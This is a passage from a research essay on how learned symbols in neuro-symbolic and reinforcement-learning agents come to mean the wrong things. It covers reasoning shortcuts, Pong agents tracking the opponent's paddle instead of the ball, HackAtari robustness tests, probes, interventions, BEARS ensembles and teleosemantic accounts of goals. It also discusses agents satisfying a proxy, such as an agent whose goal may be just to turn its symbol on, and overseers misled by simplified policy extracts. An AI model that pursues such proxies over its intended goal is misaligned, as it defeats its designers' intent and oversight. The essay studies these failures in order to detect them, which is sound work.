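In the earlier remapping, which fits, "red light" turns on for red lights or pedestrians and the other two symbols are correct. In another that fits, "pedestrian" never turns on and "red light" covers both. A car using either remapping stops and goes correctly, but its explanations may be worse. For example, the car that never uses "pedestrian" would report that it stopped for a red light when someone was crossing the road.

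Marconato and colleagues consider an ambulance that uses these symbols and follows the earlier emergency rule, which allows passing a red light when nobody is on the road. If the ambulance detects emergencies correctly and its "pedestrian" symbol works, it still stops for people, whatever else turns on its "red light" symbol. If the "pedestrian" symbol never turns on, the ambulance drives toward people on the road.

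About 89% of the 823,543 remappings are dangerous in this way, because the ambulance would drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian. Four of the seven "stop" combinations include a pedestrian. For the ambulance to stop in all four, each must map to a combination in which the "pedestrian" symbol is on, and four of the seven permitted combinations qualify. The ambulance therefore always stops for pedestrians under 4⁴ × 7³ = 87,808 remappings, about 11%. The "pedestrian" symbol turns on for pedestrians and nothing else in only 4⁴ × 3³ = 6,912 remappings, fewer than 1%.

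These percentages are not probabilities, because training doesn't pick a remapping at random. Detecting people may well be easier for a network to learn than detecting an odd combination of people and traffic lights. But if the network does learn a good pedestrian detector, that is because of the network and the images, since the stop-or-go answers don't favor one.

### How wrong the concepts can be

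Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that an extractor can have zero error on the answers and unbounded error on the concepts whenever the task's knowledge complexity is below its maximum. Their theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate, defines knowledge complexity as the average number of concept lists that the correct answer rules out. In the driving task, "go" rules out seven of the eight lists and "stop" rules out one, so if half the scenes call for "go", the average is 4. The maximum is 7, which would require every answer to leave exactly one list.

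Whether the error is unbounded depends on how we measure it. The theorem uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true list. This is 4.6 if the probability is 1% and 13.8 if it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The answers remain perfect because the rest of the probability is on other lists with the same answer. If we measured the share of wrong concepts instead, the error couldn't exceed 100%.

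The theorem allows the extractor to be any function. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result for models that use the same network to read each of *k* parts of the input separately. They required that the rules give different answers for any two different lists that each repeat a single value, such as (3, 3) and (5, 5). Addition meets this condition, so a network that read every 3 as a 5 would get the sum wrong whenever two 3s appeared together. XOR doesn't meet it, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same answer. Under this condition, the concept error must go to zero as the answer error does, though perhaps slowly. With two digits, cutting the answer error by a factor of 100 may reduce the upper limit on the concept error only by a factor of 10.

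Even if the count of shortcuts for a task is zero, a model with perfect answers may not have the right concepts, because the count leaves out remappings that spread probability over several lists, such as one that gives two lists a probability of one half each. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) therefore added a condition called extremality. When the rules give one definite answer to each list, extremality means that spreading probability over two lists with different answers must make every answer less than certain. Rules based on probability satisfy this. For example, if a list that sums to 1 and a list that sums to 2 each have a probability of one half, then each sum also has a probability of one half, so a remapping of this kind can't fit the data perfectly. Some systems that replace true and false with degrees of truth may not satisfy the condition.

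If extremality holds and the count is zero, any extractor that perfectly fits the data agrees with *f*\* on every input that the training distribution can produce. The guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs.

### Shortcuts and misrepresentation

That limit matters for the key agent. If we ignore S's 20 errors in training, we can treat the agent as a model with one concept, "key", and one rule, that an object brings a reward if and only if it is a key. Each answer leaves only one possible value for the concept, so there are no shortcuts. S still turns on for red stones, but this is consistent with the guarantee because training could produce only red keys and grey stones.

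We can see the problem by adding a second concept, "red", and counting the remappings that training permits. Every training object is either a red key or a grey stone. The learned "key" symbol must be on for red keys and off for grey stones, but the "red" symbol can be on or off, which gives two options for each kind of object. Grey keys and red stones never appear in training, so each can map to any of the four combinations of the two symbols. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 remappings. The "key" symbol is correct for all four kinds of object in 16 of them and follows colour, as S does, in another 16. If training included all four kinds, only the 16 with a correct "key" symbol would remain, and they would differ only in what the "red" symbol means.

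All these counts treat the designers' concepts as the truth. A remapping is wrong if α(*g*) differs from *g*, the list of concepts the designers had in mind. So the theorems prove that a symbol can fail to match its label, but not that it is ever wrong by its own standard, because they don't define such a standard. If the car's "red light" symbol means "red light or pedestrian", for example, then applying it to a pedestrian is not an error.

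This looks like the disjunction problem, but the disjunction is easier to justify here than in the philosophers' example of "horse, or cow at night". Taking a cow for a horse doesn't help anyone, whereas stopping was the right thing to do both at red lights and for pedestrians. On a theory based on selected function, there would therefore be good reason to give the car's symbol the disjunctive content, or perhaps a simpler one such as "reason to stop". Other shortcuts involve no disjunction. In the flipped XOR model, the symbol named "1" has the definite content "0".

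The two literatures also tend to be about different errors. Shortcuts are errors that remain when a model already fits its training data as well as possible, so more training of the same kind can't remove them. S's response to the stones in glare, by contrast, reduced the agent's reward, and a better detector would have avoided it. Under the theories of function from the earlier sections, this response counts as misrepresentation because training penalized it, and the shortcut theorems leave it out for much the same reason.

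The designers wrote "pedestrian" into β, but this doesn't settle which of the original car's symbols means "pedestrian", because "red light" and "pedestrian" play exactly the same role in its rule and we could exchange them without changing anything. The roles differ in the ambulance's rule, so it is more plausible there that the symbol in the "pedestrian" role means "pedestrian" and misrepresents whenever it stays off for one. But then the symbol would acquire its meaning, and become wrong, when the engineers installed the new rule, although the extractor had not changed.

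### Rewards instead of answers

The same mathematics applies to reinforcement learning if we replace the answer with a reward. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, studied agents in a small grid world with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent has a formal description of its task but isn't told what the items look like. The description is a machine that changes state as symbols come in and determines the reward, and it plays the role of β. A network learns to assign each observation one of five symbols (the four items and "empty cell") by trying to predict the agent's rewards.

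Five symbols allow 5⁵ = 3,125 remappings. Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and each new visit raises the reward. We can rearrange these three symbols in six ways without affecting the reward. The gem and the empty cell make no difference to the task, so each can map to either, which gives four options for every rearrangement. So 6 × 4 = 24 remappings fit, including one that only swaps the pickaxe and the lava. If the task requires a fixed order, the three symbols must keep their original meanings, and only four remappings fit.

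Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the remappings that no observations could exclude. They counted an average of 27.3 for one group of tasks and 6 for a harder group that also included things to avoid. Both averages include the correct mapping. The researchers call these numbers relatively low, and 27 is less than 1% of 3,125. These are minimums, though, because a real agent sees only some of the possible sequences of events. If it never goes near the lava, its rewards can't help settle which symbol means "lava".

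In these experiments, the agents earned almost as much reward as agents that started with the correct grounding, especially when they observed their coordinates instead of images. High reward is therefore weak evidence that the symbols are right. Swapping the symbols for the pickaxe and the gem is harmless in a task that treats the two objects alike, and causes trouble only when the agent reuses its symbols for another task.

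Training on several tasks should therefore help, because a remapping then has to fit all of them. Swapping the meanings of "pickaxe" and "lava" fits the task "visit both" but not "reach the pickaxe and avoid the lava". Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained agents on many such tasks at once, rewarding only final success and penalizing only final failure. With so little feedback, a single task gives the network very little information about its symbols. With many tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents that knew the true grounding, including on new tasks. This is good evidence that varied tasks exclude the wrong meanings that would have hurt performance on tasks of this kind, but a swap that none of the tasks penalized could remain.

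In both studies the designers supplied the rules, but the key agent learned its own policy, so its symbol and its rule could be wrong together. If S had been off for keys and on for stones, the agent would have learned to walk to objects that left S off. Marconato and colleagues call such combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. The symbols' names don't affect how such an agent behaves, and a mismatch arises only when an overseer labels the symbols afterwards.

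In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate case in Atari games. Their agents have fixed rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", but have to learn what "left of" means. Each relation is a small network that takes the relative position of two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Shindo and colleagues warn that nothing in the learning process itself stops an agent from swapping "left" and "right". That seems too pessimistic for this rule, because an agent that swapped them would walk away from the ladder and earn less reward.

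The errors were less tidy in Kangaroo, a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms to reach the top. Some agents' "left of ladder" relation turned on for positions next to a different ladder on another platform. In others, "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. Training on correct-or-incorrect answers would not have this effect, but rewards differ in size, so a relation trained on them can reflect how valuable a place is as well as what is there.

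Some of these errors are not shortcuts in the strict sense. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, agents that learned their relations from reward alone scored 1,280 on average, while agents with relations written by experts scored 3,683. Better grounding would have earned more reward, so training had failed to find the best solution. In Seaquest, another game, the scores were 953 and 983 respectively, so reward alone gave little reason to prefer the experts' relations.

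*GRAIL* also raises doubt about whether there is always a true *g* to compare with. Shindo and colleagues used a language model to write general definitions of the relations, and trained the agents to earn reward while staying fairly close to them. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their relations moved away from these definitions. In a skiing game, the learned "left of flag" turned on when the player was to the left of a flag and still uphill from it, since a skier has to steer before reaching the flag. We could call this a wrong grounding of "left" or the right one for skiing, and the designers would have to decide which before they could count shortcuts.

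### Encoders that find their own objects

The *GRAIL* agents read object positions from the game's memory. An agent that has to find objects in pixels faces a similar ambiguity one stage earlier, because training may not determine what each slot of its encoder stands for.

If *e* is an encoder, *d* is its decoder, and *h* is any reversible way of rewriting the encoder's output, then an encoder that computes *h*(*e*(*x*)), paired with a decoder that undoes *h* and then applies *d*, rebuilds every image exactly as well as the original pair. For example, if two objects are at horizontal positions *a* and *b*, the slots could store *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Neither number is the position of an object, but together they are enough to redraw the scene.

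Some rewritings are harmless, such as reordering the slots or changing the units of distance. Research on identifiability looks for conditions that rule out all the others. According to Marconato and colleagues, the known conditions include extra information about each input, several views of the same scene and limits on the form of the model. They expected these results to help with reasoning shortcuts too, but nobody had yet worked out the connection.

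For object-centric encoders, a limit on the decoder can rule out some of these wrong meanings. If the decoder has to draw each slot separately and then combine the drawings, it can't use *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because neither number alone determines where to draw an object. But it can still draw two objects from one slot, or half an object from each of two slots. The robotics encoder that merged small cubes into the robot had this kind of fault.

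Good reconstruction also doesn't determine which symbol has which meaning. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the symbols must contain enough information to rebuild the input, no two true lists can map to the same learned list. Only one-to-one remappings remain, which reduces the count from 16 to 4 for XOR and from 823,543 to 7! = 5,040 for the driving task. Those 5,040 still include the remapping that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian".

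For the key agent, reconstruction may not even separate colour from shape. In its training images, everything red was shaped like a key and everything grey was shaped like a stone. An encoder that recorded only whether an object was red could still rebuild those images quite well, because the decoder could fill in the shape from the colour, but the decoder would then draw a key when the encoder was shown a red stone.

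## Finding out what an agent's symbols track

Engineers can count shortcuts to find out which wrong meanings their training permits, but they have to test a trained agent to find out which meanings it has learned. A 2024 study of a very simple video game showed that a high score is not enough to determine this.

### The Pong agents that followed their opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on Pong and eight other Atari games, for 20 million frames each. Each policy began as a small neural network that took objects and their relations as input, which they then converted into a decision tree. By following the branches of the Pong tree, they found that the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

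This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. The agent's paddle moves through a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height varies evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and a prediction based on the opponent's paddle will typically be off by 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it will usually hit the ball if it is in the predicted place.

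Delfosse and colleagues also examined agents that learned directly from pixels. They made importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from an agent that plays Pong properly. But importance maps show only which objects affect the output, not how the network uses them.

The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. The agents with object lists and those that learned from pixels both fell to the level of random play. The researchers repaired the object-based agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training them again. The new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the repair, so the score did not reveal the fault or its removal.

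Here the policy misused symbols that represented the game accurately. The object list came from the game's own memory and was nearly perfect, and the symbols for the opponent's height and the ball's height were both correct. The policy relied on the opponent's height when it should have relied on the ball's, so checking the symbols for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The diagnosis is less certain for the agents that learned from pixels, because two explanations predict the same collapse. The agents may have had an internal state that meant "the ball is at this height" and computed it from the opponent's paddle. That state would have misrepresented the ball when the paddle disappeared. Or the agents may have represented only the paddle and followed it.

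Learned symbols can combine the two faults. The learned encoder that Grandien and colleagues tested often failed to find the ball in Pong. An agent that often can't locate the ball has good reason to rely on the opponent's paddle instead, so errors in one symbol could lead the policy to misuse another.

Their results also show that reading a simplified copy of a policy can mislead an overseer. They extracted readable rules from several neural policies. One network scored 17.4 in Pong with perfect object descriptions, but the rules extracted from it scored only 4.8. An overseer who studied those rules would have learned about a much worse player than the network. Engineers can avoid this problem by deploying the extracted rules instead of the network.

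### Simpler games that agents fail

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar faults in many games. It uses HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games, made by overwriting values in memory while the games run. Most of the variations make a game easier, so if an agent does badly on one of those, added difficulty can't be the reason.

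To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

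The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. The table gives average scores for agents that learned from pixels with two standard algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
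| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

Agents that received objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour. The decision-tree agents had the smallest overall loss of any agent type, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. But most changes to how a game works caused large losses for the object-based agents. This makes sense if a list of objects protects only the first stage of the agent. A boxer that changes colour is still listed as a boxer, so the policy receives much the same input. When the cars stop or the opponent stands still, the symbols are accurate, but they describe a situation that the policy has never had to handle.

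Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts. The evidence is good in Pong, where the decision tree shows the shortcut, but in other games a low score could have other causes. Stationary cars may be such an unusual input that the network responds to them arbitrarily. In Kangaroo, agents earn many of their points by punching monkeys, so taking out the monkeys removes a source of points as well as a danger. Overseers can tell from a drop in score that something is wrong, but they need a more specific test to find which part of the agent is at fault.

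One such test changes how the agent receives its symbols while keeping them equally accurate. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that receive each object's position on the screen with agents that receive its position relative to an anchor, usually the player. For a player at *p*ₐ and an object at *p*, the second kind of agent receives *p* − *p*ₐ. A cauldron five pixels to the player's right then produces the same input anywhere on the screen, so the agent needs to learn how to respond to it only once.

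On HackAtari variations, agents given screen positions lost 30% or 62% of their performance, depending on the type of network. Agents given relative positions lost 4% or 7%. All these agents had perfect object descriptions, so the large losses came from what the policies had learned to do with correct symbols. An agent that learned from pixels also lost only 7%. We can't compare this figure directly with the earlier study's results, which seem to contradict it, because the two studies used different sets of games and measured losses differently.

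Derstroff and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect object detection to future work. Until someone repeats these tests on agents with learned encoders, we can't say how often such agents fail because their symbols are wrong and how often because their policies misuse them.

### Probes

Overseers can find out which properties an agent's internal states track by using probes, like the ones that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. If a symbol is a single bit, like S, they can check how often the bit agrees with a property without training a classifier.

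On the thousand training objects, S agrees with "key" 98% of the time and with "red object" 98% of the time. Suppose the overseers instead collect 100 objects of each of four kinds, and S turns on for 98 red keys, 100 red stones, no grey keys and 2 grey stones. S now agrees with "red object" for 396 of the 400 objects, or 99%, and with "key" for 196, or 49%. This kind of check can reveal a label mismatch only if the examples include objects that have one property without the other.

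Overseers could also train a probe on the encoder's full output instead of on S alone. The probe might distinguish keys from stones very well, because the encoder records shape even though S ignores it. Engineers planning a repair would then know that they could build a symbol for keys without replacing the encoder, but the result would not show that the agent uses shape.

Derstroff and colleagues show that an agent can have information but hardly learn to use it. In their game Tag, an agent has to catch a moving target and ignore distractors. They trained it with positions given relative to different anchors. Subtracting one object's position from another's gives the displacement between the two, so a probe could recover the distance from player to target with every anchor. Yet the agent made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a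 distractor.

### Interventions

To find out what an agent uses, researchers have to change something and see what happens. If they change a symbol and leave the world alone, they learn what the symbol does. In the study of Go, for example, replacing an active concept often changed the agent's move. This method is the most direct way to detect misuse. In Pong, someone could give the decision tree a false height for the opponent's paddle without changing the game. If the tree then moves its own paddle to the wrong place, even though it has the correct height for the ball, it relies on the opponent's paddle height.

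Hiding the opponent is a cruder intervention than freezing it, because a policy that has always seen two paddles may behave strangely when one is missing, even if it normally makes little use of that paddle. Freezing the opponent avoids this problem, since every object is still visible and in a plausible place. The PPO agents' score in the table still fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent was frozen, which strengthens the case that they depended on its movements. The IMPALA agents' score fell only from 9 to 6, so an agent can learn Pong from pixels without depending nearly as much on the opponent's movements.

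Researchers can learn what a symbol responds to by changing one feature of the world and checking whether the symbol changes. For example, they could paint a red key grey while keeping its shape, position and lighting the same. If the symbol S turns off, it depends on colour. This test can reveal a mismatch between a symbol and its label more reliably than comparing different objects, because a grey key and a red key from two different scenes may also differ in size or background.

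Neither kind of intervention settles what S means, because S could respond in the same way and have the same effects whether it meant "red object" or "key". Interventions show misrepresentation only when S's response is wrong under every meaning S might reasonably have.

### Concept labels and extra tasks

Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train a model. According to Marconato and colleagues, a program called countrss turns the conditions on a remapping into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. A 2026 method by Takemura and colleagues checks whether the rules and data leave exactly one possible meaning for each symbol. Both can warn of possible label mismatches, but neither examines a trained model.

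The most direct way to check what a trained model's symbols track is to have people label the concepts in a set of inputs and compare their labels with the model's symbols. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for a model that chose safe actions from real dashcam images. On a scale that penalizes both missed and false detections, the model scored 72% for its actions but only 34% for its concepts.

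A full table of which true concepts produce which symbols is more informative than one accuracy figure, and it also shows whether the model has merged several concepts into one. The review by Marconato and colleagues gives a measure of this merging called concept collapse, which is 1 minus the share of possible symbol combinations that the model ever uses. The self-driving car whose "pedestrian" symbol never turns on uses only four of its eight combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A car that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" uses all eight, so its collapse is 0 even though both labels are wrong.

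Training can also use concept labels, penalizing the network for every concept it gets wrong. This discourages label mismatches, but the review warns that in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, which for 20 yes-or-no concepts means 2²⁰, or more than a million. If some combinations are left unlabelled, a flexible network may get the labelled ones right and the rest wrong. The review reports that concept labels prevented all shortcuts in benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but not in the one with real driving images. Getting the labels from a large vision model takes less human work, but such models sometimes misjudge even basic concepts.

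For the key agent, labels on the original training objects would add nothing to the information it already got from the reward. A few labelled grey keys would help more than a thousand labelled red ones.

Another remedy is to give the model a second task that uses the same concepts. The two pictures from the previous section show 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Sixty readings of the digits fit these sums. If the model must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. If it must give the product instead of comparing the digits, four remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. The review states that the sum and the product leave only the correct reading, but that requires all three tasks.

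Engineers can also add facts to the rules, such as that a light can't be red and green at once. If the driving model's data include pedestrians in front of green lights, the model can then no longer treat a pedestrian as a red light without breaking that rule. Engineers can't add facts to the rules of addition in this way without changing what addition is.

### Naming symbols after training

Engineers can let the agent learn its symbols and then work out which concept each one matches, instead of trying to control what the symbols come to mean. Grandien and colleagues did this when they named their clusters after the nearest labelled objects. The method corrects the labels if the agent has learned the right concepts but attached them to the wrong symbols. If a car's "pedestrian" symbol turns on for red lights and its "red light" symbol turns on for pedestrians, swapping the two names solves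 the problem.

This is often the situation in the tasks that Umili and colleagues studied. Marconato and colleagues report that the shortcuts left in those tasks only rename the symbols that matter and never merge them. An agent may use its pickaxe symbol for the gem and its gem symbol for the pickaxe, but it still distinguishes the two, and someone could correct the names with a few labelled pictures.

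Matching fails when the agent has merged concepts. If one symbol turns on for both red lights and pedestrians, and no other symbol distinguishes them, no choice of name will separate them. The engineers could accurately call the symbol "red light or pedestrian", but that wouldn't help the ambulance, which may pass a red light but must stop for a pedestrian. Similarly, renaming the "player" cluster in Skiing wouldn't separate the skier from the trees in it. The engineers would have to retrain the encoder, perhaps with a penalty for poor reconstruction to discourage merging, and then match the symbols.

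### Ensembles that disagree

If training leaves a symbol's meaning open, several models that solve the same task may learn different meanings for it, and their disagreements can serve as a warning. Marconato and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a method called BEARS, which trains several concept extractors, one after another, and averages their predictions. Suppose one extractor classifies both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another classifies both as "pedestrian". Both make the car stop at the right times. For either input, their average prediction gives each of the two symbols a probability of one half, while their predictions for green lights agree. The overseer can then see which symbols to distrust without anyone having to label concepts.

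Extractors with the same design may all learn the same shortcut, so BEARS rewards them for differing. Each new extractor tries to maximize

*L* + γ₁ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p̄*) + γ₂ *H*(*p*ₜ).

*L* measures how well the extractor's outputs fit the training data, and *p*ₜ is its probability distribution over concepts. The KL term measures how far this distribution is from *p̄*, the average over the extractors so far, and *H* measures how uncertain the extractor's outputs are. γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each term. In principle, covering every shortcut might require one extractor per shortcut, but the researchers found that 5 to 10 were enough for a large improvement.

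They tested BEARS on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, with training examples that fixed the meaning of 0 but not the other digits. An ordinary model was confident about every digit. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence in its concepts and its accuracy, was 69%. BEARS reduced this to 37% and was uncertain about every digit except 0. An ordinary ensemble, with no reward for conflicting concepts, reduced it only to 64%. On the dashcam images, BEARS reduced the error from 84% to 58%, which is still large.

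People can also use the uncertainty to decide where their labels would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers asked for labels on the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or used an ordinary model's uncertainty.

A single model can represent its uncertainty correctly only if it keeps track of which symbols go together. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in their review with the XOR task, in which a model can read every bit as its opposite and still get the right answer. For a picture of 1 and 0, the model should give the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. But if it is evenly split on each bit and treats the two as independent, it must give all four readings a quarter each, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which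 produce the wrong answer. An ensemble avoids this because each member uses one consistent reading. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids it with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step. In experiments, it was at least as well calibrated as BEARS.

Some agents can't easily act on this kind of uncertainty. In the system by Pannacci and colleagues, the step that tracks the task accepts only a definite symbol, so a symbol with a probability of 51% has the same effect as one with 99%. An overseer would have to record the probabilities before that step to notice the difference. Umili and colleagues had earlier built a task description that accepts probabilities, so a doubtful symbol has a weaker effect than a certain one.

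If the extractors disagree about a symbol, training did not fix its meaning, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they may all have made the same mistake. Ten copies of the key agent would all learn to turn S on for red keys and off for grey stones. BEARS rewards disagreement only on the training data, where these copies cannot disagree about S without losing reward. To find any disagreement, the overseers would have to show them red stones or grey keys, and even then all ten might follow colour because it is easier to detect than shape.

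BEARS shows that training could have given a symbol any of several meanings. The symbol may still have a definite meaning in each extractor in the ensemble, so this is also different from indeterminacy in the philosophers' sense.

### A test for the key agent

To test S, the overseers should freeze the agent's weights, so that S doesn't change during the test, and show the agent objects that fit some of the candidate meanings but not others. The table shows how S would respond under each meaning if it never made a mistake.

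| Test object | "Key" | "Red object" | "Red key" | "Reddish patch in the image" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | on | on | on | on |
| Grey key | on | off | off | off |
| Red stone | off | on | off | on |
| Grey stone in reddish glare | off | off | off | on |
| Spot of red light on a white wall | off | off | off | on |

Every column is different, so five kinds of object are enough to separate four meanings that fitted the training data about equally well. The test needs only a few objects of each kind. S detected 98% of the red keys in training. If it detected grey keys equally well, the chance of its missing three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. This assumes that the misses are independent. Three pictures of one key in a dark corner would give little more evidence than one picture, so the overseers should vary the key, the lighting and the distance.

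S will stay off for the grey keys and turn on for the red stones, so neither "key" nor "red key" describes what it responds to. It will probably also turn on for the red light on the wall, in which case "reddish patch" fits its responses best. If S is instead about objects, as Neander and Shea would argue, it misrepresents the glare and the spot of light. The responses alone don't settle whether S is about patches or objects, but either way the overseers have learned not to read it as "key".

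Next, the overseers should test what S does by manually switching it on while the agent faces a grey key and off while it faces a red stone. If S controls the agent's movements, the agent will walk to the key and ignore the stone. If it walks to the stone anyway, some other part of the network must also be guiding it, and relabelling or repairing S won't be enough. The same experiment would reveal misuse in an agent with one symbol that accurately tracked keys and another that tracked red objects, because switching the key symbol wouldn't change where the agent went.

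The engineers then need to know whether the encoder records shape at all. They can train a probe to separate keys from stones, using objects of both colours. If it succeeds on new objects, they can add a symbol for keys and train the policy to use it. If it fails, the encoder may have discarded shape, and they will probably have to retrain it as well.

Either way, the engineers should include grey keys and red stones in the new training and hold back other kinds of object, such as blue keys, for the next test. Testing with blue keys would show whether the agent has learned about shape in general or only about red and grey keys. The engineers should also test objects shaped like keys that don't open anything, because an agent that has stopped relying on colour may now be relying on the outline.

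## Reading an agent's goals from its symbols

The tests in the previous section can show what S responds to and whether it controls where the agent goes. Overseers also want to know the agent's goals, which would help them predict its behavior in new places. A natural method is to identify which symbols the agent tries to turn on and treat the meanings of those symbols as its goals.

### Describing and directing

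When a grocery list doesn't match what is in the shopping bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list was an instruction to the shopper, and in the list if it was a record of the bag's contents. Millikan (1995) uses this contrast to distinguish directive representations, which the world should match, from descriptive ones, which should match the world.

A symbol can misrepresent only if it has descriptive content, because a directive cannot be false. For example, if the shop has no milk, the word "milk" on a shopping list goes unfulfilled, but it is not an error.

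Functions can account for both descriptive and directive content. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the function of making the sign match some condition, and this match helps the consumer do its own job. The consumer of a directive sign has the function of making the world match the sign. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have focused on descriptive states, although neuroscientists regularly attribute other kinds of content, such as motor commands and error signals.

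Millikan thinks that some simple representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle, are both descriptive and directive. She considers them more primitive than a description combined with a separate directive, because an animal needs more sophisticated machinery to keep the two apart. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding this idea to standard teleosemantics makes every representation both descriptive and directive, which removes one of the main reasons for introducing the category.

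S is a good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation, since the key agent has no separate record of what is in front of it and no separate instruction to approach. S might mean "here is a key, so get it" or "here is a red object, so get it". Suppose a red stone turns S on. On the "key" reading, the description is false, and the directive goes unfulfilled because there is no key to get. On the "red object" reading, the description is true, and the agent fulfils the directive when it reaches the stone. We still have to choose between the two readings, and the agent's goal now depends on that choice, as does whether the description is true.

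### An inference from symbols to goals

The overseers' method relies on this inference:

1. The agent's policy seeks states in which S is on.
2. S means F.
3. So the agent's goal is F.

An agent can react to a symbol without seeking it. A driver brakes when a warning light comes on, but doesn't drive around to see the light. Similarly, the key agent walks when S is on, but that doesn't show that it seeks states in which S is on. It would be better evidence if the agent opened a door or took a detour because objects on the other side would turn S on.

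Butlin bases his account of goals on this kind of behaviour. He argues that a system has goals only if it produces outputs because of what they make possible later, and does so because its learning was sensitive to those effects. By this test, the image classifier AlexNet has no goals, although its parts have functions. Its label for one image doesn't affect which image comes next, and its training compares each label only with the correct one. Systems trained by reinforcement learning usually do qualify, because the training credits an action for the rewards it makes available.

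By this standard, the key agent as described so far probably has no goals. Each of its trials ends at an object, so nothing it does affects what it meets next. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin says systems that solve such problems are not generally agents. So let us suppose the key agent also has to learn to open doors, using the full learning rule. This agent opens doors because of what is behind them. Doors themselves bring no reward, but with a discount factor of 0.9, opening a door onto an object that turns S on comes to be worth 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

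Butlin thinks such an agent keeps its goals when its engineers freeze its weights, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. A system that learned to copy those actions by supervised training would have no goals. A language model that has learned only to predict the next word has none either, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. A model that earns rewards over whole conversations could have goals.

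Butlin's account supports the claim that the key agent has a goal, but not any particular view of what the goal is. He explains the agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, and keys and red objects contributed equally to that reward. He also says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind.

The inference also has a gap even if both premises are true, because the agent's goal might be for S to be on, whatever S means. Putting a red filter over its camera would turn S on without getting the agent any keys, so it would achieve that goal but not the goal of getting keys. If the agent never had access to a filter during training, training gave it no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

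### What a reward expresses

Overseers might hope to read an agent's goal from its reward function instead of its symbols. Abel and Ho treat a reward function as a piece of syntax, like a sentence, and propose that its meaning is a preference over policies, or ways of behaving, that ranks them by expected total discounted reward.

In a world of 500 red keys and 500 grey stones, the policies "approach every key" and "approach every red object" both earn 500. In a world with 250 each of red keys, grey keys, red stones and grey stones, the first policy still earns 500 but the second earns only 250. The reward program is the same in both worlds, but approaching keys earns more than approaching red objects only in the second world, which the agent never experienced.

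Some preferences over policies can't be expressed by any reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent passes through two doors in turn and can open each with a red key or a grey one. Its designers don't mind which colour it uses, as long as it uses the same colour twice. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rewards at the two doors, then

[*R*₁(red) + γ*R*₂(red)] + [*R*₁(grey) + γ*R*₂(grey)] = [*R*₁(red) + γ*R*₂(grey)] + [*R*₁(grey) + γ*R*₂(red)].

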